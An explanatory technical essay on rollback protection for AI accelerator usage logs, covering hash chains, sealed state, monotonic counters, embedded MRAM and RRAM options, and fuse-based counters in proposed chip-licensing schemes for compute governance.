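# Rollback protection for AI accelerator logs on chips without embedded flash memory

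## Why an owner can restore an old log

Rollback protection is the branch of computer security that deals with old copies of genuine data. When a device that saves its state to outside storage restarts after losing power, it must make sure that the file it loads is the last one it wrote. Phones, game consoles and cloud servers all have versions of this problem. It also arises for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, because of proposals that each chip record its own use for someone else to check later.

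The verifier, the party that checks the log, might be a regulator, a treaty inspector or the chip's maker. The owner is the party that possesses and operates the chip. The log has to survive a loss of power, but the manufacturing processes used for leading AI chips offer no rewritable memory on the die (the piece of silicon itself) that could hold it. The log is therefore stored on a nearby drive or memory chip, which the owner controls. To hide last week's activity, the owner can replace the file with a copy from the week before. This is a rollback attack, in which someone replaces stored state with an older copy that was once valid, removing the record of later events.

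### How the chip keeps its log

A log entry might give the number of arithmetic operations since the previous entry and a fingerprint of the program that ran. The chip links its entries with a cryptographic hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the chip computes for each new entry eᵢ

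hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The result is a hash chain, and its latest value, hₙ, is the log head. Change one operation count in the third entry and h₃ changes, and so does every value after it. A verifier with a trustworthy log head can therefore take the full list of entries from the owner, without trusting the owner at all, recompute the chain and compare the last value.

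The verifier can trust the log head because it is signed by the root of trust, a small security processor on the chip that holds the chip's keys. When the verifier requests the state of the log, it sends a nonce, a number used once. The root of trust signs the log head together with the nonce, so the owner can't pass off a recording of an earlier answer as a new one.

To resume after a power cut, the chip must save the number of entries, the log head and any running totals in outside storage. Before they leave the chip, the root of trust encrypts them with a key that only this chip has and attaches an authentication tag, a check value that nobody can compute without the key. This is called sealing. The owner holds the sealed file but can't read it or change it without being detected.

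### Putting back last week's file

Suppose the chip restarts every Monday. At the end of week 10, the drive holds a sealed file, S₁₀, and the owner copies it. During week 11, the chip runs a job that the owner wants to hide. The chip logs the job accurately, and a new file, S₁₁, replaces S₁₀ on the drive.

The owner now cuts the power, which erases the chip's working memory. The owner then replaces S₁₁ with the copy of S₁₀ and restarts the chip. The root of trust loads the file, verifies the tag, decrypts the contents and continues from the log head of week 10, so the week 12 entries link to that head. When the verifier next requests the log, it receives entries for weeks 1 to 10 and then week 12. The chain is consistent, the signature is valid and the nonce is correct.

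The cryptography all worked, but none of it ensures freshness, meaning that the stored state is the latest and not merely authentic. The hash chain is consistent because the week-10 head is the correct head for a log that stops in week 10. The tag would have exposed any alteration of S₁₀, but nobody altered it. Encryption keeps the owner from reading the file but not from copying it. The signature proves that the chip made the statement. The nonce proves that the answer is new, even though the state it describes is old.

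A better file format alone cannot stop an owner from restoring an old log. At a restart, the root of trust has only the file and whatever survived on the chip without power. If only fixed keys survived, the chip is in the same state as at the end of week 10, when S₁₀ was the latest file and the chip had to accept it. Given the same keys and the same file, it will accept S₁₀ again. Generating fresh random numbers at start-up doesn't help, because the chip has no earlier value to compare them with.

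A date inside the log file doesn't prove that the log is current. To check the date, the chip would need a battery-powered clock that keeps running when the main power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes such real-time clocks as a form of monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but never fall, even when power is lost. But if the owner restored a week-old log, even with a perfect clock the verifier would see only a week with no entries, and the owner could say that the chip was switched off.

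So something has to have changed since week 10 that the owner can't change back. It can be a memory on the chip or a record held by another party whom the chip consults.

### What one trusted number would do

The memory can be tiny because it only needs to hold a monotonic counter. To save its state, the chip seals a file with the next number and raises the counter to match. At a restart, it accepts a file only if the file's number matches the counter. For example, if the counter is at 11, the chip rejects S₁₀, which carries the number 10, so the owner can't restore that state by keeping a copy of the file.

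The chip could also store the log head in trusted memory. This takes 256 bits, compared with a couple of dozen for a counter, but it identifies a particular file rather than just a number.

Each save takes two steps, raising the counter and writing the new file, and the power can fail between them. If the chip raises the counter first and loses power before the new file reaches the drive, every existing file has too low a number. The chip rejects them all, and an honest owner can no longer use the accelerator. Writing the file first avoids this, provided the chip also accepts a file numbered one ahead of the counter. But an owner who repeatedly interrupts the chip between the two steps can then collect several different files with the same number and choose which one to restore. A counter alone therefore doesn't guarantee state continuity, which means that a program resumes only from its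 latest state and can always resume after a crash.

O'Gara and colleagues warn designers that an attacker could choose when a chip loses power. One defense is to keep the running value in ordinary on-chip memory and add a capacitor with enough charge to copy the value into flash memory when the supply fails. Without a capacitor, the chip can write every increase to flash at once, or it can round the stored value up by some amount at each start to cover increases that the last power cut may have erased. Flash is slow to write and wears out, so for fast-changing quantities such as operation counts they suggest saving at intervals, perhaps hourly, and using a capacitor to save the remainder when power fails. These methods all need flash, which the leading AI chips lack on the die. O'Gara and colleagues also mention burning on-chip fuses one after another, which suits rare events.

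### Restarts, forgeries and forks

An owner can roll back the log only by restarting the chip. While the chip has power, it can keep the log head in SRAM, on-die memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Changing the drive during that time doesn't roll back the log, because the chip takes its state from SRAM, and any old entry it reads from the drive has to match the head stored there. The defender therefore needs to check freshness only once per start. This is still hard, because the saved value must be up to date whenever the power goes off, and the owner chooses when that happens.

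A forger needs the signing key or a broken hash function to produce an entry or log head that the chip never made, whereas a rollback reuses genuine ones. Deleting the log file is also a form of rollback. If the chip takes a missing file to mean that it has never run, the owner can return it to its initial state without having kept an old copy. A chip therefore needs at least one permanent mark showing that it has been used, and a rule for what to do when a used chip finds no file.

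Forking means running two copies of one state. From S₁₀ the owner could run a week of permitted work and save the result, then restore S₁₀ and run the week it wants to hide. The log now has two continuations, each internally consistent, and the owner can show the first to one inspector and keep working from the second. On a single chip with its own sealing key, only one copy can run at a time and every switch between them is a rollback, so a counter that blocks rollback also blocks forking. If two chips shared a key, both copies could run at the same time without a restart, which is a good reason to give each chip its own key. Forking is easier to expose than plain rollback, because two signed log heads with the same entry number and different hashes prove cheating if someone compares them. After a plain rollback, the owner discards the unwanted branch, so this proof exists only if someone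 had already received a signed head from that branch.

### Who wants these logs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for such logs. In this scheme, the firmware of each data-centre chip freezes the chip at random moments, copies the part of the neural network in its memory, and logs a hash of the copy, either in nonvolatile memory on the chip or with a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for training records that account for each hash.

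Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, if the owner has 100,000 chips. This assumes that each chip logs one hash every ten days on average, and that the hash is still there when the inspector arrives. A chip that spends 30 days on a forbidden run logs about three hashes. If the owner can restore a copy of the log made before the run, doing so erases these hashes, and inspectors will find no trace of it in the 771 chips they check.

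O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally that secure memory is "an essential enabling technology for AI governance", because so many of the proposed mechanisms need to keep data through a power cut, such as keys, licences, the number of licences already used, the total number of operations ever performed, and a record of what kind of computation took place. They think the ordinary configuration storage in a modern chip comes close to meeting this need, except that governance would require stricter security and more frequent rewriting. Frequent rewriting is the harder requirement to meet.

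The meter isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and puts on-chip metering under "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that it would take four more years for enough of the chips to be in use. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia meant them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset such counters. Even a flawless meter, if its total is stored in a file the owner can restore, will report whatever total the owner last put back, with a valid signature.

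On 3 December 2026, US Senate Banking chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The legislation concerns where chips are, not what they compute. An amendment text of 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require exported chips, within a year of enactment, to carry a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them.

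### The example chip

The table compares designs for a single accelerator that works for five years and restarts once a week, or 260 times in all. Five years is on the long side (O'Gara and colleagues assume about three), which leaves some margin for chips that get a second owner. For each design, the table gives the number of times the chip must update its trusted memory over those five years. The last column shows how much computation a power cut can erase if it comes just before the next save, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second, Shavit's round figure for an H100.

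| Log head saved | Updates in five years | Bits needed to count them | Operations one power cut can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each weekly restart | 260 | 9 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Daily | 1,825 | 11 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hourly | 43,800 | 16 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Every minute | 2,628,000 | 22 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Every second | 157,680,000 | 28 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

A counter needs little memory, since 28 bits can count every second of the chip's life. The difficulty is the number of writes, because rewritable cells survive only a limited number of them (their endurance) and fuses can't be rewritten at all.

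Saving less often leaves more use unrecorded when a chip loses power. Across 100,000 such chips, one lost day comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An owner who cut the power shortly before every daily save would never have any use logged. Counting a full interval as used at each start would prevent this, but it would also overcount honest owners' use. With daily saves, 260 restarts could add as many as 260 days of use that never happened, out of 1,825. With hourly saves, they could add at most 260 hours, or about 11 days, which an owner could probably accept.

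### The two owners

How good a design is depends on what the owner can afford to do to the chip, and here two cases need separate answers.

One kind of owner expects inspections and must avoid visible tampering, because a cut package or a broken seal would be as bad for it as an incriminating log. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" for such an owner, which will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. With unlimited physical access, it could in principle defeat a chip's signing and firmware checks, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would find. Ansari builds on the same idea and argues that governance hardware needs to be tamper-evident, on the model of nuclear inspections, but not tamper-proof.

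That argument does not cover rollback. The owner only has to copy a file and turn a machine off and on, which data centres do all the time, and this leaves no mark on the chip. Ansari thinks that even a government laboratory able to edit the circuits of one chip could not economically do so for thousands, whereas restoring a file on thousands of machines is cheap and routine administration. As long as the state is stored on an ordinary drive, tamper evidence will not reveal the owner's easiest attack.

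The other owner doesn't have to hide physical tampering, perhaps because its chips are smuggled or because it is a government that has stopped admitting inspectors. It can open the package, swap a memory chip or cut a battery lead. It may still want to roll back the log, because the chip itself might stop working once a licensed total runs out, or because a remote verifier might still accept the chip's signed reports. A design has to withstand this owner's physical tampering, or at least fail in a way that stops the chip from signing.

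In both cases the keys inside the root of trust are assumed to be safe. An owner who had extracted them could sign any log and would not need to restore an old one.

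## Embedded MRAM at 8 nm and the gap to AI chips

The most direct protection against rollback would be a small rewritable memory on the accelerator die itself. The root of trust could update the log head there, and the owner couldn't put an old value back without getting into the silicon. Microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and household appliances, have long had such a memory in the form of embedded flash. Data-centre accelerators have none, because embedded flash stops at manufacturing processes several generations older than theirs. Two newer kinds of memory go further, and in June 2026 engineers presented versions for 5 nm and 4 nm chips. (Names such as "5 nm" label a generation of process and no longer measure any particular part of a transistor.)

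### Why flash stops at about 28 nm

A transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate exceeds a threshold. A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer under the gate that can hold electrons. Electrons in this layer raise the threshold, so the chip reads the bit by applying a voltage between the high and low thresholds and checking whether current flows. Insulation around the layer keeps the electrons in place for years without power. In some designs the layer is a conductor, called a floating gate. In others, such as the cell in Infineon's *Embedded Flash IP Solutions*, it is silicon nitride, which traps the electrons.

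The chip writes or erases a flash cell by pushing electrons through insulation, which takes a much higher voltage than ordinary logic uses. This voltage doesn't fall as the rest of the chip shrinks. In one nitride design, it had stayed the same since the 65 nm generation, according to a talk at the Flash Memory Summit (2017). The chip therefore needs high-voltage transistors and separate high-voltage routing, according to the chip-design site Design & Reuse. To make them, the factory needs extra masks, the stencils that pattern each layer. Each extra mask adds work on the whole wafer, however little flash each chip contains.

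Estimates of the number of extra masks vary widely. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits*, Sam Geha of the chip maker Cypress gives 8 to 13 at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. *Emerging Non-Volatile Memory 2024* (Yole Intelligence, 2024) gives more than 25 at 28 nm. *Emerging NVMs Reaffirm Potential* (Alfaro, Bertolazzi and Jolivet, 2023), also from Yole, gives about 40, but that may count the masks for the entire chip. The Flash Memory Summit talk claimed only five for the nitride design.

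Yole reports an industry consensus that embedded flash will end at 28 or 22 nm because of cost, not a limit to scaling. In 2016 and 2017, Renesas, a Japanese microcontroller maker, showed working flash cells on a 16/14 nm process that uses FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that chip makers adopted at around 16 nm. This contradicts Geha's later claim that nobody could integrate flash with FinFETs. But Renesas didn't expect to have a product before 2023, and by then the newer memories were cheaper to add.

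### Magnetic and resistive memory

Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores a bit as a direction of magnetisation. Each cell has two magnetic layers separated by a film of magnesium oxide thin enough for some electrons to pass. One layer's magnetisation is fixed, and the other's can flip. The cell's resistance is lower when the two point the same way than when they point in opposite directions. The chip reads the bit by measuring this resistance, and writes it by sending a larger current through the cell to flip the second layer. Resistive memory, or RRAM, is also read by measuring resistance, but it stores the bit in a film of metal oxide that a voltage pulse can make more or less conductive.

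Neither kind needs a modified transistor to hold the charge. The factory can finish the transistors first and then build the memory among the layers of metal wiring above them, with only an ordinary transistor or two below to select each cell. Yole estimates that this adds three masks or fewer.

The wiring layers also cause problems. Later manufacturing steps heat the magnetic layers, which narrows the gap between the two resistances and makes read errors more likely. Etching can also redeposit metal on the side of a cell and short-circuit it. Chip makers dealt with these problems on older processes first, and TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) describes most commercial MRAM and RRAM as 20 nm-class.

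The exception it names is a 16 nm automotive MRAM from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company NXP, which as of May 2026 had only recently reached the market. According to Mobility Outlook's *NXP TSMC to deliver first 16 nm FinFET embedded MRAM*, the memory can rewrite 20 megabytes of code in under three seconds, compared with about a minute for flash, and lasts for up to a million updates.

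### Samsung's 8 nm memory

At the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2025, engineers reported an embedded MRAM two generations newer, a 128-megabit array that Samsung built on an 8 nm process. Electronics Buzz's *2025 MRAM Global Innovation Forum to Spotlight Key Tech Breakthroughs* names Samsung's Jeong-Heon Park as the presenter of the same device.

Samsung designed its 8 nm embedded MRAM for cars. *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) reports a cell area of 0.017 square micrometres, reads in 8 nanoseconds and full operation from –40 to 150°C. Fewer than one cell in a million had a short circuit, and write and retention error rates were also below one in a million. Car makers often ask for more than 20 years of retention at high temperature. This conflicts with making the memory easy to write, because a magnetic layer that flips easily is also more likely to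 flip by itself. Samsung's engineers adjusted the fixed layer to balance retention against ease of writing.

Nenni gives no endurance figure for the 8 nm memory. *14nm FinFET Node Embedded MRAM Technology for Automotive Non-Volatile RAM Applications*, by Oh, Park and colleagues, reports 10¹² writes per cell, 100-nanosecond writes and ten years of retention at 150°C for Samsung's previous generation. That endurance figure is only a rough guide, because Samsung might have traded some endurance for density or retention at 8 nm.

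Samsung said in April 2026 that yields of its 8 nm MRAM were good enough for mass production (Mertens, 2026, *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*). A month later, two design companies taped out an edge AI chip that uses this MRAM and is meant for robots, cars and PCs (Semicon Leaders Asia, 2026, *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out*). *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) describes another small AI processor, which keeps its model weights in RRAM on a 12 nm die. Some AI chips will therefore have rewritable on-die memory, but those that train large models will not.

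### How much memory the log needs

The example accelerator would use almost none of this capacity. Each record would take 316 bits, with 28 for the counter, 256 for the log head and 32 for a check code that shows whether the write finished. The chip should keep two records and overwrite the older one each time, so that a power cut during a write always leaves one intact. The two records would take 632 bits, and Samsung's array could hold more than 200,000 such pairs. At 0.017 square micrometres per cell, one pair would cover about 11 square micrometres of a die that might measure 800 square millimetres, though the read and write circuits would need more room than that.

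Keeping the log head on the die also solves the crash problem, which a bare counter does not. The chip first writes the new sealed file to the drive, next to the old one, and then writes the new record on the die. If the power fails before the record is complete, the chip accepts only the old file, and if it fails afterwards, only the new one. An honest owner always has the file the chip will accept.

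Endurance isn't a problem either. A memory that survives 10¹² writes could save more than 6,000 times a second for five years. The speed of the drive that holds the sealed file would limit the save rate long before the memory's endurance did. NXP's figure of a million writes is enough for hourly saves. Saving once a second for five years takes 158 million writes, which the chip could handle by rotating through 158 records instead of two, using about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes.

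Such a small memory can also tolerate a higher error rate than a car's can. According to the programme for an MRAM forum at IEEE IEDM (2023), the initial error rate must be far below one in a million to leave error correction enough margin at the end of the memory's life. At one error per million bits, an array of 128 million bits would have an average of 128 wrong bits, while a 632-bit memory would have about a 0.06% chance of any error at all. If the chip stored every bit three times and took the majority, that chance would fall to about two in a billion, assuming errors are independent.

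Yole notes that MRAM's sensitivity to magnetic fields could slow its adoption, although this isn't critical for many practical uses. The sensitivity also creates a risk that car makers don't face in this form, because an owner with physical possession of an AI chip might try to scramble the cells with a strong field. This would not restore an old log head, since that would take control over each bit, and the check code would expose the damage. The chip must then refuse to sign anything rather than start a new log.

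### The gap to data-centre chips

Nvidia's H100 uses a 4 nm-class TSMC process, and its Rubin generation uses a 3 nm-class one. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines* that Nvidia inference chips and parts for AI memory are expected to fill Samsung's 4 nm lines through 2027. TSMC's next process for AI and high-performance computing, A16, was due to enter mass production in late 2026, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). The date has since moved to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

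Samsung's 8 nm process is far behind these. Samsung first got it working in 2017, and it was the company's last process before the switch to extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *삼성 파운드리, DUV 쓰는 8나노 공정 '8LPU' 2세대 내놓는다* that it is meant for car electronics, robots and edge AI, which don't need anything as expensive as 2 nm. The MRAM for it arrived more than eight years after the logic. With the same delay, MRAM for A16 would arrive in the mid-2030s, when AI companies will have moved to newer processes.

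Researchers have built embedded memory on manufacturing processes closer to those of AI chips than commercial products use. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 Technical Program* (2026) reports that Samsung demonstrated the first embedded MRAM at 5 nm, which works from –40 to 150°C with error rates that meet car makers' requirements. It also reports that engineers from TSMC and National Tsing Hua University built RRAM cells on TSMC's 4 nm process without extra masks. They put the oxide film in the contact between a transistor and the wiring, which every chip already has. They say the same structure can be adapted to later generations, including the nanosheet transistors that follow FinFETs, and name AI among its uses. Their abstract gives no endurance figure, and the research cells are still some way from a memory that customers can order.

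Samsung's and TSMC's published plans for 5 nm MRAM are both aimed at cars. *Samsung eyes next-generation 5 nm eMRAM auto chip by 2027* (Hwang, 2023) reported that Samsung's 2023 roadmap set a date of 2027 for 5 nm MRAM. Mertens's more recent account gives the end of 2026 in one place and the end of 2027 in another. TSMC was only starting to develop 5 nm MRAM and 6 nm RRAM, according to MRAM-Info's *TSMC to develop 5 nm MRAM technology in Europe*.

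The main obstacle is probably a lack of demand. The 4 nm and 5 nm results make a physical barrier unlikely, and a process with no extra masks would remove most of the manufacturing cost. Qualification takes years, but manufacturers pay for it when they expect customers, and Yole expects microcontrollers to bring in more than 80% of the revenue from these embedded memories in 2029. Microcontrollers need nonvolatile memory on the die to store their programs. TechInsights' *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM* notes that faster processors on leading-edge processes do without it. An accelerator can load its firmware from a flash chip on the circuit board, and AI chip designers want more capacity and bandwidth from on-die memory. A requirement to keep tamper-resistant logs would give them a reason to ask for a few hundred permanent bits. Lasting five years in a data centre is also less demanding than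 lasting 20 years in a car.

### A second die in the package

Designers don't need to wait for a 3 nm memory, because the memory can sit on a separate die inside the accelerator's package. Semiconductor Engineering's article mentions this approach for cars, with a 14/16 nm processor next to a proven 28 nm flash die. Geha warned that a die sharing a package may have to withstand 150°C where the chip is rated for 125°C. Automotive MRAM meets the 150°C requirement. AI packages already combine several dies, placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. TSMC plans packages with up to 24 such stacks for 2029, according to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028* (2026).

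Nonvolatile memory for the log could also go in the HBM stacks. Each stack sits on a base die that communicates with the processor, and some base dies in the current generation, HBM4, are made with ordinary logic processes. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports that SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm-class process, for which TSMC has been developing both MRAM and RRAM. *Samsung's next AI memory chip leverages its 2nm process* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Samsung uses its own 4 nm process and will move to 2 nm for HBM5. Like accelerators, base dies are therefore moving to processes more advanced than those with embedded MRAM. They would also need a separate command path for the log, because software that the owner controls constantly reads and writes HBM.

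Moving the memory to a second die exposes the link between the dies. On a single die, the owner would have to tap microscopic wires buried in the chip. Wires between dies run through the package, so the owner can't reach them from the circuit board but can reach them by opening the package. If the memory die simply returns its contents on request, an owner with access to those wires can record its response in week 10 and replay it in week 12. This is the same rollback attack as before, carried out on the link instead of the drive.

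To prevent this, the manufacturer can give both dies a shared secret key when it assembles the package. The accelerator sends a nonce with each read, and the memory die returns the stored value with an authentication tag that covers the nonce, so an old recording fails the check. Writes need the same protection, or the owner could block an update and forge the confirmation. The memory die therefore needs cryptographic circuits and a safe place for its key, which makes it similar to the separate security chips that some manufacturers put on the circuit board, but harder to reach.

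Even the plain link may be enough against an owner who expects inspections, because opening the package leaves damage. An owner who doesn't mind visible damage could defeat the plain link on every chip it opened. With the authenticated link, that owner would have to attack the memory die or extract its key. Cutting the wires wouldn't help, provided the accelerator doesn't sign when it gets no response from the memory die.

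Neither on-die MRAM nor a second die can help with accelerators that are already in use. One-time fuses are the only lasting storage on those dies that an owner can't rewrite.

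## Counting with one-time fuses in Petrie's licensing designs

Most advanced chips, including AI accelerators, have some memory that the chip can write once and never erase. Manufacturers use it for serial numbers, keys and settings they work out during testing. An owner can't return a written bit to its original state without repairing or rewiring the silicon, so these bits can serve as a monotonic counter. Two proposals for licensing AI chips use them this way. The number of bits limits how high the counter can go, because each bit can record only one event.

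### Writing a permanent bit

An eFuse stores a bit in a narrow conducting link made of metal or silicon with a metallic coating. The chip writes the bit by sending enough current through the link to break it or push much of its metal aside, which sharply raises its resistance. The chip reads the bit by passing a much smaller current through the link and measuring the resistance.

An antifuse starts as an insulator, usually the thin film under a transistor's gate. The chip writes it by applying a voltage high enough to break down the film, which leaves a conductive path. The chip reads it by applying a low voltage and checking for a current.

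Neither eFuses nor antifuses need manufacturing steps beyond those for ordinary logic, so chipmakers can include them on processes where flash isn't available. A write usually takes between a microsecond and a fraction of a millisecond. An eFuse takes up far more room than a bit of ordinary memory because it needs a large transistor to carry the writing current. Antifuses can be smaller, but they need a voltage above the chip's normal supply, which comes from an outside source or from a charge pump, a circuit that turns a low voltage into a high one.

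A write can also fail partway, leaving the link partly intact or the film not fully broken down, and the chip may then read the bit as unwritten. Losing power during a write can have the same effect. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the manual for an open-source root of trust, warns that a reset during a write can corrupt the stored value. OpenTitan's controller also blocks writes to any word (a group of bits it handles together) that already holds data, because a second write may damage the memory. Under that rule, a counter would use up a whole word for every count.

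A fuse counter "wears out" only in the sense that it runs out of unwritten bits.

### One bit for each count

Ordinary binary counting doesn't work with fuses because a burned bit can't return to zero, and going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require two bits to do so. A fuse counter therefore counts in unary. It burns one more bit for each increment, and its value is the number of burned bits, so 0001 is one, 0011 is two and 0111 is three. With N bits, it can count to N.

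No encoding allows more than N updates with N fuse bits, because each new value must burn at least one more bit. Otherwise, the owner could return to an earlier value. To count every second for five years, the example chip would need 28 bits for a rewritable counter but 158 million for a fuse counter.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, uses unary counters to record the oldest firmware version a chip may load. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* requires this encoding because the alternatives would either require changing a 1 to a 0 or give no protection against rollback. The fuse-writing command in CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* can set more bits in a field that already has some set, and it fails if the new value would clear any of them.

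A bad bit does more harm in a counter than in a serial number. If a burned bit reads as 0, the counter goes back by one, and the previous log file becomes valid again. Memory designers would normally guard against this with an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits calculated from the data. But the check bits are also fuses, and counting would require some of them to change back from 1 to 0, which a burned fuse can't do. In a simple Hamming code, burning the first data bit sets the first and second check bits to 1. The second data bit affects the first and third check bits, so when the chip burns it too, the first check bit has to return to 0. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* rules out error-correcting codes for counters because the checks would probably fail after two burned bits.

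OpenTitan avoids this problem for the states that a chip passes through between factory and retirement. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* describes specially constructed words, each of which the chip can overwrite with a later one while keeping the check bits consistent. Constructing these words takes work for every step, which is manageable for a short sequence. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip allows only 24 state transitions and attempts in total.

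Caliptra's recommended method is simpler. The chip burns three copies of each bit and counts the bit as burned if any copy reads as 1. If each write independently had a one in a thousand chance of failing, all three copies would fail about once in a billion. A majority vote would lose the bit about three times in a million, because two failures would be enough. But when any copy is accepted, a single false 1 raises the count, and the chip then rejects an honest owner's latest file. CHIPS Alliance still prefers accepting any copy to a majority vote, because one-time bits are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by themselves.

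This method also copes with power cuts. A half-finished write can't lower the count, and Caliptra completes it at the next start.

### A licence number in eFuses

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a firmware update that would stop an accelerator from working without a current licence from a regulator. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries an ID number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week of use at 1.7 gigahertz, roughly an H100's clock speed.

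When the chip starts or its current licence runs out, it looks for a new licence. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the allowance of cycles is reasonable. The licence ID must also be larger than any the chip has used before. If the licence passes, the chip records the ID, adds the allowed cycles to a usage meter and begins work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip stops until it gets another licence.

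An owner would want to roll back the record of used IDs. If it were on an ordinary drive, the owner could keep reusing the last licence by restoring a copy of the record from before that licence was used. Petrie notes that signing the record wouldn't prevent this and suggests counting licences in spare eFuses, with the same kind of counter that stops a chip from loading old firmware. Since every number uses up a bit, the regulator should issue consecutive IDs. If the owner skips from licence 57 to licence 60, the chip has to burn three bits.

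The chip keeps the remaining allowance of cycles in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner loses any unused cycles. This is deliberate, because if the chip saved the balance externally, the owner could use the cycles and then restore the file with the higher balance. Updating the balance in fuses would use them up far too quickly. In effect, the chip counts the whole licence as used in advance, so the owner can't gain cycles by turning it off.

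Petrie guesses that chips have "maybe 10s or 100s" of unused eFuse bits and suggests issuing larger licences if there are too few. Larger licences need fewer renewals, but every power-off still uses up a licence, whatever its size. The example chip restarts 260 times in five years. With 50 spare bits, it would run out of licences in less than a year, and larger licences would just waste more licensed time at each restart. With 300 bits, week-long licences would barely last the five years if the owner timed restarts to coincide with renewals. Restarts in the middle of a week would require more licences, up to about 520 in all.

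Even the number of free bits on a real accelerator is unknown. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions rollback protection for firmware, from which Petrie infers that the product has some protected non-volatile memory, though not how much of it is free. The brief attributes the protection to a component called the CEC, which checks the firmware before the GPU may boot from it. The CEC appears to be a separate controller, so the protected memory may not be on the accelerator die. In that case, a licence counter stored in it would need an authenticated link to the accelerator, as a second memory die would.

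A licence counter gives the verifier a number that doesn't depend on any file. A count of 100 shows that the chip has accepted at most 100 licences, which in Petrie's example would be 10¹⁷ cycles. Unlike a log, the counter doesn't record what the chip computed. Petrie would have the chip sign reports of its licence use, so that regulators can check whether an owner is stockpiling licences before they issue more.

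### Antifuses in thousands of blocks

The firmware design relies on one root of trust and one counter, so a single successful physical attack could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data, and disables it unless the block itself has recently received a licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

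In Petrie's main design, each block generates a random nonce and accepts only a licence made for that nonce, so it needs no lasting memory. Petrie also wants some blocks that don't depend on random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound. These blocks would build the nonce from a fixed block ID and a licence counter made of antifuses. Each used licence burns one antifuse, so the counter never returns to an old value and the nonce never repeats.

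Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses per block would be enough for daily licences over five years, or 1,825 days. Restarts reduce this margin because a block's allowance returns to zero at every power-on, so a restart partway through the day wastes the rest of that day's licence. If 260 restarts waste half a licence each on average, the block needs 1,955 licences in total. If each restart happens just after a renewal, the block needs nearly 2,085 and runs out of antifuses a few months early.

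Petrie gives a size for the blocks, but not for the antifuses. A block's logic takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. If each block had 2,000 antifuses, the chip would need 20 million. At an assumed one square micrometre each, they would cover 20 square millimetres, or 2.5% of an 800-square-millimetre die, which is several times the logic's share. With 1,000 blocks, or with antifuses in only a tenth of the blocks, the area needed would be easy to accept.

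In a footnote, Petrie warns that writing an antifuse depends on a high-voltage source outside the block, which an attacker might disable. The counter would then stay where it was, the block would produce the same nonce again, and the owner could reuse the old licence. To prevent this, the block should burn the antifuse first, read it back, and add the allowance only if the antifuse reads as written. An owner who disabled the voltage source would then have a chip that doesn't run. The check should also be stricter than an ordinary read, so that a half-written bit can't pass once and read as unwritten later. Caliptra's start-up code makes a similar check after burning a firmware version fuse.

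### Writing fuses only when the power fails

A chip can protect many more saves than it has fuses if it burns fuses only at shutdown. *Integrated Circuit Data Protection* (Le Roy, Muthukumaran and Tamagno, 2025), a patent granted to Qualcomm, describes a processor that keeps sensitive data in external memory and protects it with a counter stored in one-time fuses. An earlier patent, *Fuse-based anti-replay mechanism* (2018), describes the same kind of counter.

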